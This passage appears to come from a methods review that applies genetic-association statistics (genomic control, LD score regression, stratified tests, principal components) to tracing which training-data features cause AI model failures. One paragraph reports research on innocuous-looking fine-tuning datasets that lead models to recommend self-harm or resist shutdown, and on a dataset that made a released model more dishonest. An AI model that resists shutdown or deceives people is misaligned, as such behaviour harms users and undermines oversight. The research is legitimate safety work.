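Even 50 features give a rough estimate of λ. With m independent null features, the standard error of λ is about 2.3λ/√m. A λ of 2 has a standard error of about 0.66 with 50 features and 0.21 with 500. Features that a supplier always delivers together provide less information than the same number of independent features.

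The last step is to divide every statistic by λ and look up new p-values. To compare studies of different sizes, geneticists also rescale λ to the value it would have with 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls:

λ₁₀₀₀ = 1 + (λ − 1) × (1/cases + 1/controls) / (1/1000 + 1/1000).

For Devlin and Roeder's sample of 2,000 cases and 2,000 controls, this correctly converts a λ of 3 back to 2. *Genome-wide mega-analysis identifies 16 loci and highlights diverse biological mechanisms*, a study of epilepsy, reports both the original and rescaled λ for this reason. The rescaled value is only for comparison, and researchers should still divide their test statistics by the original λ.

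Rescaling can greatly change how two values of λ compare. Singh, Southam and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for Genomic Inflation Leads to Loss of Power*, calculated a λ of 1.387 for a combined analysis of 74,124 people with type 2 diabetes and 824,006 without, which rescales to 1.003. A λ of 2.0 in a sample of 50 failing and 150 passing models would rescale to 14.3. The models would be far more closely related through shared history than the people, even though the two original values don't look very different.

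### Forum text after the correction

In the invented example of 200 models from two suppliers, forum text had no effect on the failure rate, but its chi-square statistic in the pooled table was 8.64. Suppose the researcher tests several hundred other features of the same training sets and finds a median statistic of 0.91. Then λ is 2.0, and the statistic for forum text falls to 4.32, with a p-value of about 0.04, so the false association is still significant at the usual threshold.

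The false link between forum text and failure survives genomic control because forum text differs between the suppliers more than most features do. Supplier A produced 80% of the failing models (40 of 50) but only 40% of the passing ones (60 of 150). For any harmless feature, the false gap between failing and passing models is this difference of 0.4 multiplied by the difference in how common the feature is at the two suppliers. For forum text it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which matches the observed gap between the 68% of failing models and 44% of passing models that have forum text. For features that occur in about half of the models, λ ≈ 1 + 24D², where D is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the suppliers. A λ of 2.0 therefore means a typical difference of about 20 percentage points, while the difference for forum text is 60 points.

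The corrected p-value would still be right for a feature picked at random from the list, since about four in a hundred harmless features would show an association this strong. But researchers seldom pick features at random. They investigate the ones that stand out, which are those that differ greatly between suppliers. If forum text had the strongest association of 100 features in a scan, a Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 12.1, and its test statistic is below that even before division by λ.

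Genomic control stops the test statistic from growing without limit as the sample grows. With 2,000 models in the same proportions, the uncorrected statistic would be 86.4, but λ would rise to about 11, so the corrected statistic would be about 7.9. As the researcher added more models, the corrected statistic would level off at around 8.6.

The method does worse if most features are equally common at both suppliers and a few differ a great deal. Suppose that nine tenths of the features do not differ, and the rest differ as much as forum text. The median statistic then rises only slightly, and λ is about 1.28. The corrected statistic for forum text is 6.8, with a p-value of 0.009, and a tenth of all the features have similar results. On a quantile plot, they would look like a cluster of real associations.

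Dividing by λ can also hide a real effect. Suppose half of each supplier's training sets contain bad medical advice, and the advice makes models fail more often. At supplier A, 25 of the 50 models trained with the advice fail, compared with 15 of the 50 trained without it. At supplier B, the counts are 8 of 50 and 2 of 50. Differences between the suppliers cannot explain this gap, because the advice is equally common at both.

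| Feature | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it | Chi-square | After dividing by 2.0 | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum text (harmless) | 34% | 16% | 8.64 | 4.32 | 0.04 |
| Bad medical advice (harmful) | 33% | 17% | 6.83 | 3.41 | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the researcher would blame the harmless feature and clear the harmful one. No choice of λ could prevent this, because dividing all the statistics by the same number never changes their order. Rakovski and Stram (2009) make this criticism of genomic control in *A Kinship-Based Modification of the Armitage Trend Test*. Like mixed models, their test uses estimates of how closely each pair of people is related, so it can reorder the statistics as well as shrink them.

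Devlin and Roeder's simulations show how much power genomic control loses when the kinship is real and the method's assumptions hold. One setting had 1,000 cases, 1,000 controls and 400 markers, ten of which affected the disease, with an allele correlation of 0.001 within each group. Trend tests with a Bonferroni correction found an average of 9.7 of the ten, along with 13.4 false positives. A Bayesian version of genomic control found 6.5, with 0.3 false positives. In a harder setting, with 100,000 markers and a correlation of 0.01 among the cases, the ordinary tests produced more than 14,000 false positives per scan. Genomic control produced 0.3 and found about half of the true markers.

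### When many small effects are real

Genomic control assumes that more than half of the tested markers have no association with the disease. That seemed safe in 1999, but many traits have since been found to be polygenic, meaning that a very large number of variants each have a tiny effect. The median marker may then have a slightly raised statistic because it affects the trait or lies close to a variant that does. Jian Yang and colleagues showed in 2011 that λ rises with sample size for this reason, even without population structure.

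Singh and colleagues confirmed the pattern for type 2 diabetes. They calculated λ for three combined analyses, each using the same roughly ten million variants. λ was 1.387 with 74,124 cases, 1.402 with 80,154 and 1.676 with 242,283. In *Meta-analysis identifies novel risk loci and yields systematic insights into the biology*, a study of male-pattern baldness, λ was 1.303 for all markers but fell to 1.16 when the researchers removed the 63 regions with significant associations.

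When λ is high because of real effects, dividing by it loses real discoveries. Singh and colleagues corrected the two smaller diabetes analyses and checked the results against larger ones. In the worst case, genomic control removed 151 of 380 independent loci, or 39.7%. It also removed nearly all of the false positives, but there were very few. This comparison probably makes the uncorrected results look better than they are, because the largest analysis includes everyone from the smaller ones, so a bias in the original data could reappear there and count as confirmation. Many of the contributing studies had also applied their own correction before they were combined.

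The value of λ also depends on which markers are included. The original report on the smallest of these analyses gave a λ of 1.013 for the same people. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to rare variants, which the original calculation included and theirs mostly left out. Studies have little power to detect the effect of a rare variant, so the variant's test statistic stays close to what chance would give. Most words in a corpus are also rare, so a λ calculated from the whole vocabulary could be low even if the statistics for common words were badly inflated.

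Polygenic effects are probably at least as common in text as in disease. In Gardner and colleagues' scan of a dataset of sentence pairs, even "for" and "to" were significantly associated with a label. In the filtered pool of websites that Thrush and colleagues studied, nearly every site was associated with the benchmark. A researcher would calculate a large λ from such scans but would not know how much of it was due to the sample.

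Composite features are even harder to correct. In a transcriptome-wide association study, geneticists use a weighted sum of many variants to predict how active a gene is, then test the prediction against a trait. *Pervasive polygenicity of complex traits inflates false positive rates* reports that the variance of the resulting z-score is about 1 + Nh²Φ. Here N is the sample size, h² is the trait's heritability (the share of its variation that genes account for), and Φ is a number that differs from gene to gene, so no single λ is right for all genes. A later paper, *A gene-specific variance-control approach corrects polygenicity-driven inflation observed in transcriptome-wide association studies*, finds the same problem in every method that tests such sums against a polygenic trait. Many interesting features of training data, such as a toxicity score or a reading level, are also weighted sums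 of many small properties, so each may need its own correction.

### Separating real effects from confounding

Linkage disequilibrium, or LD, is the association between alleles at different loci, which is usually strongest between close neighbours. Bulik-Sullivan, Loh and colleagues (2015), in *LD Score Regression Distinguishes Confounding from Polygenicity in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, use it to divide the inflation into two parts. The LD score of marker j, written ℓⱼ, is the sum of its squared correlations with the markers around it, including itself. A marker with a high score stands in for many neighbours, so it has more chances of standing in for one that affects the trait. If there are many small effects, its statistic should be higher. Kinship and random drift between populations, by contrast, should inflate a marker's statistic by the same amount whether it has many correlated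 neighbours or none. The expected statistic is

E[χ²ⱼ] = Nh²ℓⱼ/M + Na + 1,

where N is the number of people, M is the number of markers and a measures the confounding. The researcher plots the statistics against the LD scores and fits a line. Its slope reflects the real effects. Its intercept, the value at an LD score of zero, is 1 + Na, so any excess over 1 is an estimate of the confounding.

For example, with 50,000 people, a million markers and a heritability of 0.4, the slope is 0.02. Without confounding, the expected statistic is 1.2 for a marker with a score of 10 and 3 for a marker with a score of 100. If confounding adds 0.1 to both statistics, the slope stays the same and the intercept rises from 1 to 1.1.

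Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues simulated one trait with stratification and no real effects, and another with many real effects and no stratification. λ was 1.32 for both, and their quantile plots looked the same, but the intercept was 1.30 for the first trait and 1.006 for the second. In a more realistic test, they used the genotypes of about 22,000 Europeans to simulate a trait with causal variants only on the first half of each chromosome, plus an environmental difference between north and south. Any inflation on the second halves had to come from stratification, and the intercept matched that inflation in every run.

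On real data, their method attributed most of the inflation to real effects. In a schizophrenia study of about 70,000 people, the mean statistic was 1.613 and λ was 1.484, but the intercept was only 1.070. Confounding would account for about 11% of the excess in the mean. *Genome-wide analysis in over 1 million individuals of European ancestry* reported a λ of 1.82 and an intercept of 1.23 for systolic blood pressure, and estimated the share due to confounding at about 9%.

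The intercept can be misleading if the LD scores come from a population that doesn't match the sample, or if all the causal variants are rare. Singh and colleagues found that dividing by the intercept still removed up to 25.2% of the diabetes loci. Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues say it's better to correct for confounding directly when individual genotypes are available.

### Could text have linkage scores?

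A researcher can compute a counterpart of the LD score for a training-data feature by adding up its squared correlations with all the other features in a collection of models. But the regression also requires that confounding be unrelated to this score. In European genomes, Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues found only a negligible correlation between a marker's LD score and how much its frequency differed between populations. In a collection of training sets, a feature's score could be almost equivalent to how much its frequency differs between groups of training sets.

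The two-supplier example shows why. Suppose that each feature occurs in about half of the models, and that features go together only because suppliers deliver them together. Two features that differ between the suppliers by D₁ and D₂ then have a correlation of D₁D₂. Feature j's score is a sum of squared correlations, so the part that comes from other features is proportional to Dⱼ². The false inflation of its statistic, about 24Dⱼ², is also proportional to Dⱼ². The plot of statistics against scores would therefore be a sloping line with an intercept no higher than 1, and the regression would classify all of the confounding as real effects and appear to show that there was no confounding.

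A better score might use correlations within a single source. "Patient" and "diagnosis" occur together in almost anyone's writing. But words that occur with many others in this way tend to belong to a topic, and websites differ mainly in their topics. So a word's score might still rise with how much its use differs between sources. A researcher with data from several known sources could check this by plotting the two against each other. Until someone does, LD score regression has no dependable counterpart for training data.

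### Choosing null features

The alternative is to calculate the inflation only from features that should have no effect on the behaviour. Devlin and Roeder suggested something similar for studies of a few candidate genes, using widely spaced markers from the rest of the genome as the comparison.

In 2004, the statistician Bradley Efron proposed a more general version, which he called an empirical null. The researcher uses the central bulk of the z-scores to estimate the mean and standard deviation of z-scores without a real effect, instead of assuming they are 0 and 1. Genomic control estimates only the spread and keeps the mean at zero. This is reasonable for alleles, because the choice of which of the two alleles to count at a marker is arbitrary. But the presence of a feature is not interchangeable with its absence. A large training set contains more of nearly every topic and style than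 a small one, so if models with larger training sets also fail more often, nearly every feature will look harmful.

Researchers who study drug side effects have the most experience with chosen controls. A negative control pairs a treatment with an outcome they don't expect it to cause. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of ingrown nails in a comparison of two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin. Neither drug should cause ingrown nails, so any apparent difference between them reflects chance or bias in the study.

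With enough negative controls, a researcher can estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the bias. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* gives the resulting test. If β̂ is the estimated effect and s its standard error, the calibrated z-score is

z = (β̂ − μ) / √(σ² + s²).

For forum text, the natural logarithm of the odds ratio is 0.99 and its standard error is 0.34, so the ordinary z-score is 2.9. If the null features had a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the calibrated z-score would be 1.4, with a p-value of about 0.16, and the false association would no longer be significant. With a mean of zero, the z-score would be 2.0 and the association would remain just significant, as it does under genomic control.

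In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) concluded that most observational drug studies would report a significant effect where none exists. Calibration reduced the rate of such errors to the intended 5%. They applied the same calibration to the published literature and estimated that at least 54% of findings with p < 0.05 were not actually significant.

A recent example is *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, which used 22 negative controls. Before calibration, ten were significant at a threshold of 0.00625. By chance alone, only about one such study in eight would have any significant controls. After calibration, none of the controls were significant, and neither were the results for any of the eight skin diseases. This is weak evidence that the calibration worked, because the researchers had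 estimated the bias from the same 22 controls. But the ten false positives show that the original design was unreliable. *Objective study validity diagnostics* also recommends using negative controls to check a study's design as well as to correct its results. A researcher with a λ of 14.3 after rescaling may do better to find a better sample than to divide the test statistics by λ.

Calibration assumes that the bias in the comparison of interest is exchangeable with the biases of the controls, so null features have to vary with provenance about as much as the feature under test. Whether a training set has an even number of documents is a poor control. It can't affect harmful answers, but it also doesn't differ systematically between suppliers, so a hundred features of this kind would give a λ of about 1 even in a heavily confounded sample. British spelling, date formats and the style of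 quotation marks are better candidates.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, give reason to doubt that such features have no effect. They searched automatically for small fine-tuning datasets that read like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated area, such as whether it recommends self-harm or resists being shut down. They collected 6,575 of these, covering eight behaviours. Most contain about 150 questions and answers. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted a dataset's side effect correctly in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%.

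So a researcher can't establish that a feature is null by reading the text and finding nothing wrong. However, the collection can't be used to estimate how often ordinary data has side effects, because Ye and colleagues used methods such as evolutionary search to find data that does. A dataset also qualified if it clearly raised the rate of the behaviour, even if the increase wasn't large. And the model was fine-tuned only on that dataset, whereas a date format is usually one small property of a large and varied training set. Still, side effects do turn up without a search. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset for teaching business skills that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which the company discovered only after release.

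Using the median limits the error from a few badly chosen null features. If 5% of the supposedly null features have strong real effects, λ is about 13% too high, and if 10% do, it is about 28% too high. Both errors make the correction too strict, so they hide real effects but don't create false ones. Controls that vary too little between suppliers are more dangerous, because they make λ too low, which lets false effects through.

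A feature that was left out of the training data is a safer null feature. Suppliers deliver text with file names, compression formats, upload times and web-page code, which developers usually strip out before training. These features differ between suppliers, but once removed they can't influence the model. If upload time is associated with harmful answers, the cause must be something else correlated with it, which is the kind of bias λ is supposed to measure. The researcher would still have to show that these features differ between suppliers as much as forum text does, which requires knowing the suppliers. A researcher who knows them can also compare models within each supplier, where the gap for forum text was zero.

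## Adjusting for known data sources

Genomic control applies the same correction to every feature because it uses no information about which models belong together. A researcher who has recorded where each training set came from can compare models within each source and then combine the results across sources.

### The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test

Statisticians developed the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel (CMH) test in the 1950s to combine two-by-two tables from separate groups of patients. The researcher draws up one table per source, or stratum. In stratum k, which has nₖ models, aₖ is the number of models that have the feature and fail. If the feature and failure were unrelated within the stratum, the expected value of aₖ would be

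Eₖ = (models with the feature × models that fail) / nₖ

and its variance would be

Vₖ = (with the feature × without it × fail × pass) / (nₖ²(nₖ − 1)).

The test statistic combines the strata:

CMH = (Σ(aₖ − Eₖ))² / ΣVₖ.

If there is no association in any stratum, it follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

In the example of 200 models, supplier A has 80 models with forum text, and 40 of its 100 models fail. The expected number of failures among models with forum text is 80 × 40/100 = 32, which equals the observed number. For supplier B, the expected number is 20 × 10/100 = 2, which also equals the observed number. Both differences are zero, so the statistic is zero.

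For bad medical advice, which does make models fail in this example, the expected numbers are 20 and 5, and the observed numbers are 25 and 8. The differences add up to 8 and the variances to 8.33, so the statistic is 64/8.33 = 7.68, with a p-value of 0.006.

| Feature | Pooled chi-square | After genomic control (λ = 2.0) | CMH statistic | Adjusted failure rate with the feature | Adjusted failure rate without it |
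|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum text (harmless) | 8.64 | 4.32 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Bad medical advice (harmful) | 6.83 | 3.41 | 7.68 | 33% | 17% |

Genomic control could not change the order of the two features, but stratification ranks them correctly. The stratified test can still miss effects that go in opposite directions at different suppliers, because it adds up the differences before squaring them. A feature that causes five extra failures at one supplier and prevents five at the other also has a statistic of 0. The researcher should therefore look at each supplier's table as well.

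### The backdoor formula

The last two columns of the table come from a formula that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for estimating causal effects. It gives the failure rate that would result if someone gave every model the feature, whatever its supplier:

P(fail | do(feature)) = Σ P(fail | feature, s) × P(s),

where the sum runs over the suppliers s, and "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. For forum text, this is 40% × 0.5 + 10% × 0.5 = 25%. The rate without forum text is the same, because neither supplier's failure rate depends on it.

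The pooled rate of 34% is an average of the same two failure rates, weighted by each supplier's share of the models with forum text (0.8 and 0.2). The backdoor formula instead weights them by each supplier's share of the whole sample, and it uses those whole-sample weights for models without forum text too.

The result is a causal effect only if the supplier meets Pearl's backdoor criterion. This requires that the supplier not be a consequence of the feature, and that adjusting for it block every path by which a common cause could link the feature to failure. The adjustment corrects for customers of A being more likely than customers of B to skip a safety step, but it leaves confounding within a stratum, as when the customers of A who buy forum text are the ones who skip the step.

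Geneticists call this approach structured association, but they usually have to infer the strata first. A program sorts people into ancestral populations using markers whose frequencies differ between populations, and the researcher then tests for association within each population. Zhang, Wang and Deng (2008), in *Comparison of Population-Based Association Study Methods Correcting for Population Stratification*, simulated samples in which half of the cases but only a tenth of the controls had Yoruba rather than European ancestry. Structured association produced too many false positives with 40 ancestry markers, and the false-positive rate came close to the intended 5% only with 120 or more.

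### How easily a classifier recognises a source

Adjusting for a recorded source matters even when its text looks ordinary, because data carries traces of its source that people tend to miss. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested this for images in an experiment called "Name That Dataset". A trained classifier could identify fairly reliably which of several standard collections a picture came from.

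Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, ran the experiment on text, using seven public training datasets filtered from the same web archive, Common Crawl. A classifier with 160 million parameters assigned single passages to C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb, three datasets filtered in similar ways. It was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone, the classifier reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on 100 passages.

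No single property explained the classifier's accuracy. It distinguished C4 from FineWeb with 87.4% accuracy on the original text and 79.5% after a language model had rewritten every passage. Accuracy fell to 72.4% when Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and other formatting, and to 63.5% when the classifier was given only word counts. A feature such as list formatting could therefore be associated with a behaviour simply because it indicates which dataset the text came from.

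The traces also carry over into trained models. Mansour and Heckel took three models, each trained on a different dataset, and generated text from each with a one-word prompt. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.2% of this text to the right dataset, close to its 89.8% accuracy on the original data. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test to identify which model wrote a text.

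### Confounding by provenance

In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a text classifier relies on such traces. They used 4,405 extracts from hospital notes, which medical students had labelled for signs of drug abuse. The label was positive for 41.1% of the notes from the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from a second collection, MIMIC-III. The gap probably reflects how people selected the notes rather than how common drug abuse was among the patients.

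A classifier can use this gap without understanding anything about drugs. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, express this as a formula. If a property of the text has no direct connection with the label, then

P(label | property) = Σ P(label | source) × P(source | property).

If a note's layout indicates with 90% certainty that it came from Washington, the layout alone implies a 39% chance of a positive label (0.9 × 41.1% + 0.1 × 19.8%). A layout that points just as strongly to MIMIC-III implies 22%. This shortcut works as long as the two rates stay the same. If the hospitals change how they select notes, the classifier will make errors.

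Landeiro and Culotta (2016) introduced the usual remedy in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the presence of each word, with two extra columns for the confounder. In the hospital example, the first column would be v, a fixed number, for notes from Washington and 0 for the rest, and the second would be the reverse. They assume a new document's source is unknown, so they compute a prediction for each possible source and average the predictions with the backdoor formula.

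The two source columns can matter among thousands of word columns because the regression penalises large coefficients. They predict the label well, so the regression can use smaller coefficients on words that only indicate the source. A larger v strengthens this effect, because a smaller coefficient on a source column then has the same effect on the prediction and is penalised less.

Landeiro and Culotta tested the method by classifying 6,000 Twitter users as New Yorkers or Angelenos, with gender as the confounder. They chose the samples so that, for example, 90% of the men in the training data lived in New York but only 10% of the men in the test data did. With the most extreme reversals, adjustment with v = 10 was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary regression. When training and test data matched, it was at most about 2 points less accurate. The coefficients of words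 such as "makeup" and "bestie" moved close to zero, while place words such as "brooklyn" kept most of their weight.

### Prediction and effect estimation

Landeiro and Culotta use Pearl's formula, but they say their goal is prediction, not causal inference. It would make no sense to claim that writing "brooklyn" causes someone to live in New York. Showing that a classifier stays accurate when sources shift does not establish that a feature's effect has been estimated correctly, or vice versa.

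Among the 200 models, those trained on forum text fail about twice as often as the others. If the suppliers' shares stay the same next month, a developer can use this difference to decide which new models to inspect first. Adjusting for the supplier would remove that information. But a developer who wants to know whether deleting forum text would reduce failures needs the adjusted rates, which are the same with and without forum text.

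A robust classifier can also rely on features that have no effect. If a harmless phrase accompanies bad medical advice at every supplier, it will predict failure however the mix of suppliers changes. Reading penalised coefficients as effects is also a problem, because the penalty makes them too small by design.

Landeiro and Culotta (2016) also pursued the other aim in *Reducing confounding bias in observational studies that use text classification*, where they estimated how location affects people's general mood, with gender as the confounder. They report that adjustment gave more accurate effect sizes over a range of confounding strengths. Their study is closer to the problem of forum text and failure, although the outcome still describes people rather than trained models.

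### When adjustment helped and when it did not

In their experiment on hospital notes, Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on 2,000 notes. Of these, 50% of the notes from Washington and 20% of those from MIMIC-III had positive labels, so the ratio of the MIMIC-III rate to the Washington rate was 0.4. They varied this ratio between 0 and 10 in test sets of 500 notes. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a classifier ranks every positive note above every negative one.

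Adjustment helped when positive notes from MIMIC-III became more common than in training. With word-presence data, the adjusted classifier scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher. With Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns each note into a list of 384 numbers, it scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher at the largest shifts. But when the ratio fell below 0.4, the unadjusted classifier did better by 0.01 to 0.02, probably because Washington notes were then positive even more often relative to MIMIC-III notes, which made the learned shortcut of favouring them more reliable.

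Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) followed up in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* by adding hate-speech data from two sources. One had 41,144 texts, mostly written by annotators for the purpose, and 46% were hateful. The other had 10,703 sentences from a white supremacist forum, and 11% were hateful. For each classifier, they fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of the ratio in the test data, so a slope of zero means the shift has no effect. In one typical setting for hate speech, adjustment changed the slope from −0.041 to −0.002 for word-presence data. For text representations from the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters), the slope only went from −0.040 to −0.021. The larger models were no more robust than the smaller ones.

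The method seems to suit neural networks even less when the whole network is trained. Tan and colleagues built DeconDTN-Toolkit, a software library for testing what they call provenance shift, in which the sources stay the same but their label rates change after training. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on data in which positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, then tested it with the ratio reversed. They measured accuracy on the combination of source and label that the classifier handled worst.

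On the three datasets with distinct sources, ordinary training averaged 0.57. Fifteen elaborate methods for making classifiers robust averaged between 0.56 and 0.62. Discarding examples until source and label were unrelated did best, at 0.65, and repeating the scarcer examples reached 0.64.

Tan and colleagues report results for backdoor adjustment separately from this comparison because its inventors did not intend it for fully fine-tuned networks. On the hospital notes, it scored 0.52, against 0.83 for ordinary training. On four other datasets, it did worse than ordinary training on two and better on two. The comparison was uneven because they tuned the settings for ordinary training but used defaults for backdoor adjustment. Still, a drop of 0.31 is too large to dismiss. A plausible explanation is that a large network can still pick up the source from the text, even when a separate input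 supplies it.

This result suggests caution about assuming that a neural network has adjusted for data source just because it was given a source label. It doesn't count against the CMH test, or against the formula when a researcher applies it directly to a table of failure rates.

Balancing works for tables too. The researcher could keep 20 models with forum text and 20 without from each supplier, so that forum text is equally common at both. If the failure rates stay the same, 10 of the 40 models with forum text fail, as do 10 of the 40 without. However, this discards 120 of the 200 models.

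Some recorded variables aren't worth adjusting for. A variable that is barely related to the feature can't create much of a false gap, even if it is strongly related to the outcome. Landeiro and Culotta (2018) give an example in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, where they classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Adjusting for the reviewer's gender made the classifier slightly worse, apparently because men and women wrote such similar reviews. Adjusting for the type of business improved performance by up to 20%.

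### The overlap condition

All of these methods require overlap: each source must include some models with the feature and some without it. Suppose every model from supplier A has forum text and 40% of them fail, while no model from supplier B has forum text and 10% of them fail. The backdoor formula requires the failure rate of A's models without forum text, but there are no such models. The CMH statistic becomes 0/0 because each stratum has zero variance.

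Several explanations fit these data equally well. Forum text may add 30 points to the failure rate while the suppliers are otherwise the same, or it may have no effect and A's other data may cause the whole difference. Forum text may even prevent failures, if A's other data are bad enough. Testing more models of the same two kinds would give more precise estimates of the 40% and 10% failure rates, but would not show which explanation is correct.

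A penalised regression is dangerous in this situation because it still produces an answer. With Landeiro and Culotta's two source columns and an equal penalty on every squared coefficient, the regression attributes 1/(1 + 2v²) of the association to the feature. That share is a third when v is 1 and about half a percent when v is 10, so it depends on the researcher's choice of v and not on the data.

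Weak overlap is nearly as bad. If 99 of A's 100 models have forum text and only one of B's does, the total variance in the CMH test is 0.33, compared with 5.33 in the original example. The 200 models provide about as much information as 12 did in that example, and the result depends almost entirely on two models, the one from A without forum text and the one from B with it.

A few exceptions can still be valuable. Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of Canadian politicians from their speeches, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. Every Liberal was in the governing party in the 36th Parliament, but the Conservatives governed in the 39th. The confounder coincided with the label rather than with a feature, but the difficulty is similar. With five examples from the later parliament, balancing the data by discarding examples beat every other method by 5 to 15 points.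 By the time there were 58, backdoor adjustment had overtaken it. For forum text, the equivalent would be to obtain some of A's data without the feature, or some of B's data with it.

### Small, misrecorded and mixed sources

Finer strata remove more confounding but leave fewer models in each. Five suppliers, ten base models and four release years give 200 combinations, so 200 models would average one per stratum. A stratum with one model contributes nothing to the CMH test, and a stratum with two contributes only if the models differ both in whether they have the feature and in whether they pass. The test remains valid with many small strata, but most of the sample may drop out.

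The backdoor formula works less well, since a failure rate from one model can only be 0% or 100%. Researchers can fit a regression that assumes the effects of supplier, base model and year add up, but their results depend on that assumption wherever a combination is missing. Tan and colleagues note that when a confounder has many rare categories, the rarest category needed for the analysis limits the usable sample.

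Merging strata brings the confounding back. If a spreadsheet lists suppliers A and B together as "purchased data", the stratified test has only one stratum, and the statistic for forum text is 8.60, almost the same as before adjustment. Errors in the record have a similar effect. If a random 20% of the models are recorded under the wrong supplier, the failure rates among models recorded under A are about 38% with forum text and 25% without it, and among those recorded under B they are 25% and 12%. The adjusted gap is 13 points, so adjustment removes only about a quarter of the original 18-point gap. Even with 5% of the records wrong, a gap of almost 5 points remains.

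Landeiro and Culotta saw the same pattern when they deliberately mislabelled the gender of Twitter users. With the correct genders, adjustment raised the F1 score, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, from 0.78 to 0.82, but most of this gain disappeared as they added errors. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), they propose estimating how strongly the true confounder is related to the label, then revising the recorded values until they match that estimate.

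A source can also be a mixture. For example, two suppliers may buy text from the same two websites, one taking 70% of its text from the first website and the other taking 30%. Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished the websites would identify the right supplier for only 70% of passages. Mansour and Heckel describe this as a fundamental limitation of dataset recognition. Mixing is also a problem for adjustment, because training sets from the same supplier may contain different proportions of text from each website. If the first website provides both the forum text and some bad medical advice, the amounts of the two will be correlated across training sets from the same supplier, and stratifying by supplier will not remove that correlation.

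Recording the share of each training set that comes from each website, and adjusting for those shares, would be better. Where developers have not disclosed the shares, the models' output may give a rough estimate. Mansour and Heckel generated 2,048 texts from each of two models with known training mixtures and sorted them with a classifier trained on the original sources. The estimated shares were close to the true ones for most sources. The classifier's main error was assigning some general Common Crawl text to C4, which is a filtered part of Common Crawl.

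## Adjusting for hidden groups and related models

A researcher needs a record of who supplied what to compare models within each supplier. Geneticists often lack the equivalent record of ancestry, but they can calculate how closely people resemble each other from hundreds of thousands of genetic markers per person. Principal-component adjustment summarises this resemblance in a few scores per person, while a mixed model uses the resemblance between every pair of people.

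### Principal components

Component adjustment became a standard tool after Price, Patterson and colleagues (2006) published *Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies*. The researcher starts with a table that has one row per person and one column per marker, filled with allele counts of 0, 1 or 2. In each column, the researcher subtracts the mean and divides by √(2p(1 − p)), the standard deviation expected at allele frequency p. If Z is the resulting table and M is the number of markers, the similarity matrix is

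K = ZZᵀ/M.

The entry Kᵢⱼ is positive if people i and j share more alleles than an average pair, and negative if they share fewer. For models, the columns would be training-data features, each divided by its standard deviation.

A principal component is a set of scores, one per person (in linear algebra, an eigenvector of K). The first component, v₁, accounts for as much of the pattern in K as a single set of scores can, and each later component accounts for as much as possible of what remains. If the sample comes from two populations, the scores on v₁ form two clusters. The scores vary gradually when ancestry does, and the researcher doesn't have to sort people into groups.

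The researcher then adds the first few components to the regression of the outcome y on the marker x:

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + Σⱼ γⱼvⱼᵢ + eᵢ,

where the sum runs over the first J components, e is noise and β is the association that remains after the adjustment. Ten components is a common default. The correction is largest for markers whose frequency varies most with ancestry, so unlike genomic control, it can change the order of the results.

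In the invented example of 200 models, suppose the researcher does not know which supplier each model came from but has recorded 300 features besides forum text, and these features typically differ between suppliers by 20 percentage points. The first component would then mostly separate A's models from B's. If the features vary independently within each supplier, the correlation between the component and the true supplier is about 0.95 by a standard approximation. Adjusting for the component would reduce the false gap for forum text from 18 points to about 2, or to about 0.3 with 3,000 features.

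Adjusting for components also works better than genomic control when only a tenth of the features differ between the suppliers, but those features differ greatly. They are correlated with one another, which is enough for the first component to separate the suppliers.

Components may fail to reveal groups that differ only slightly. *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (Patterson, Price and Reich, 2006) developed significance tests for components and described a threshold below which structure is practically undetectable and just above which it is easy to detect. For two equal-sized groups of models, and features that each occur in about half of the models, the typical difference in feature frequency between the groups must exceed 1/(nM)^¼, where n is the number of models and M is the number of features. With 200 models and 300 features, that is about 6 percentage points. Two suppliers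 who differ by less than this on most features could still have very different failure rates.

If the feature under test was also used to build the components, part of it appears twice in the regression, and the components can absorb its effect. Mai and Alquier (2021), in *Understanding the population structure correction regression*, derived the resulting bias and compared the usual method with one that leaves out the tested variable when building the components. In data on 599 lines of wheat with 1,279 markers and ten components, the two methods gave similar estimates for most markers, but for 55 markers they differed by more than half of the usual estimate. Geneticists often leave out the whole chromosome that contains the tested marker, because its neighbours carry much of the same information. Training data isn't divided into chromosomes, so a researcher testing forum text would have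 to decide which related features to leave out with it, such as slang, short replies and usernames.

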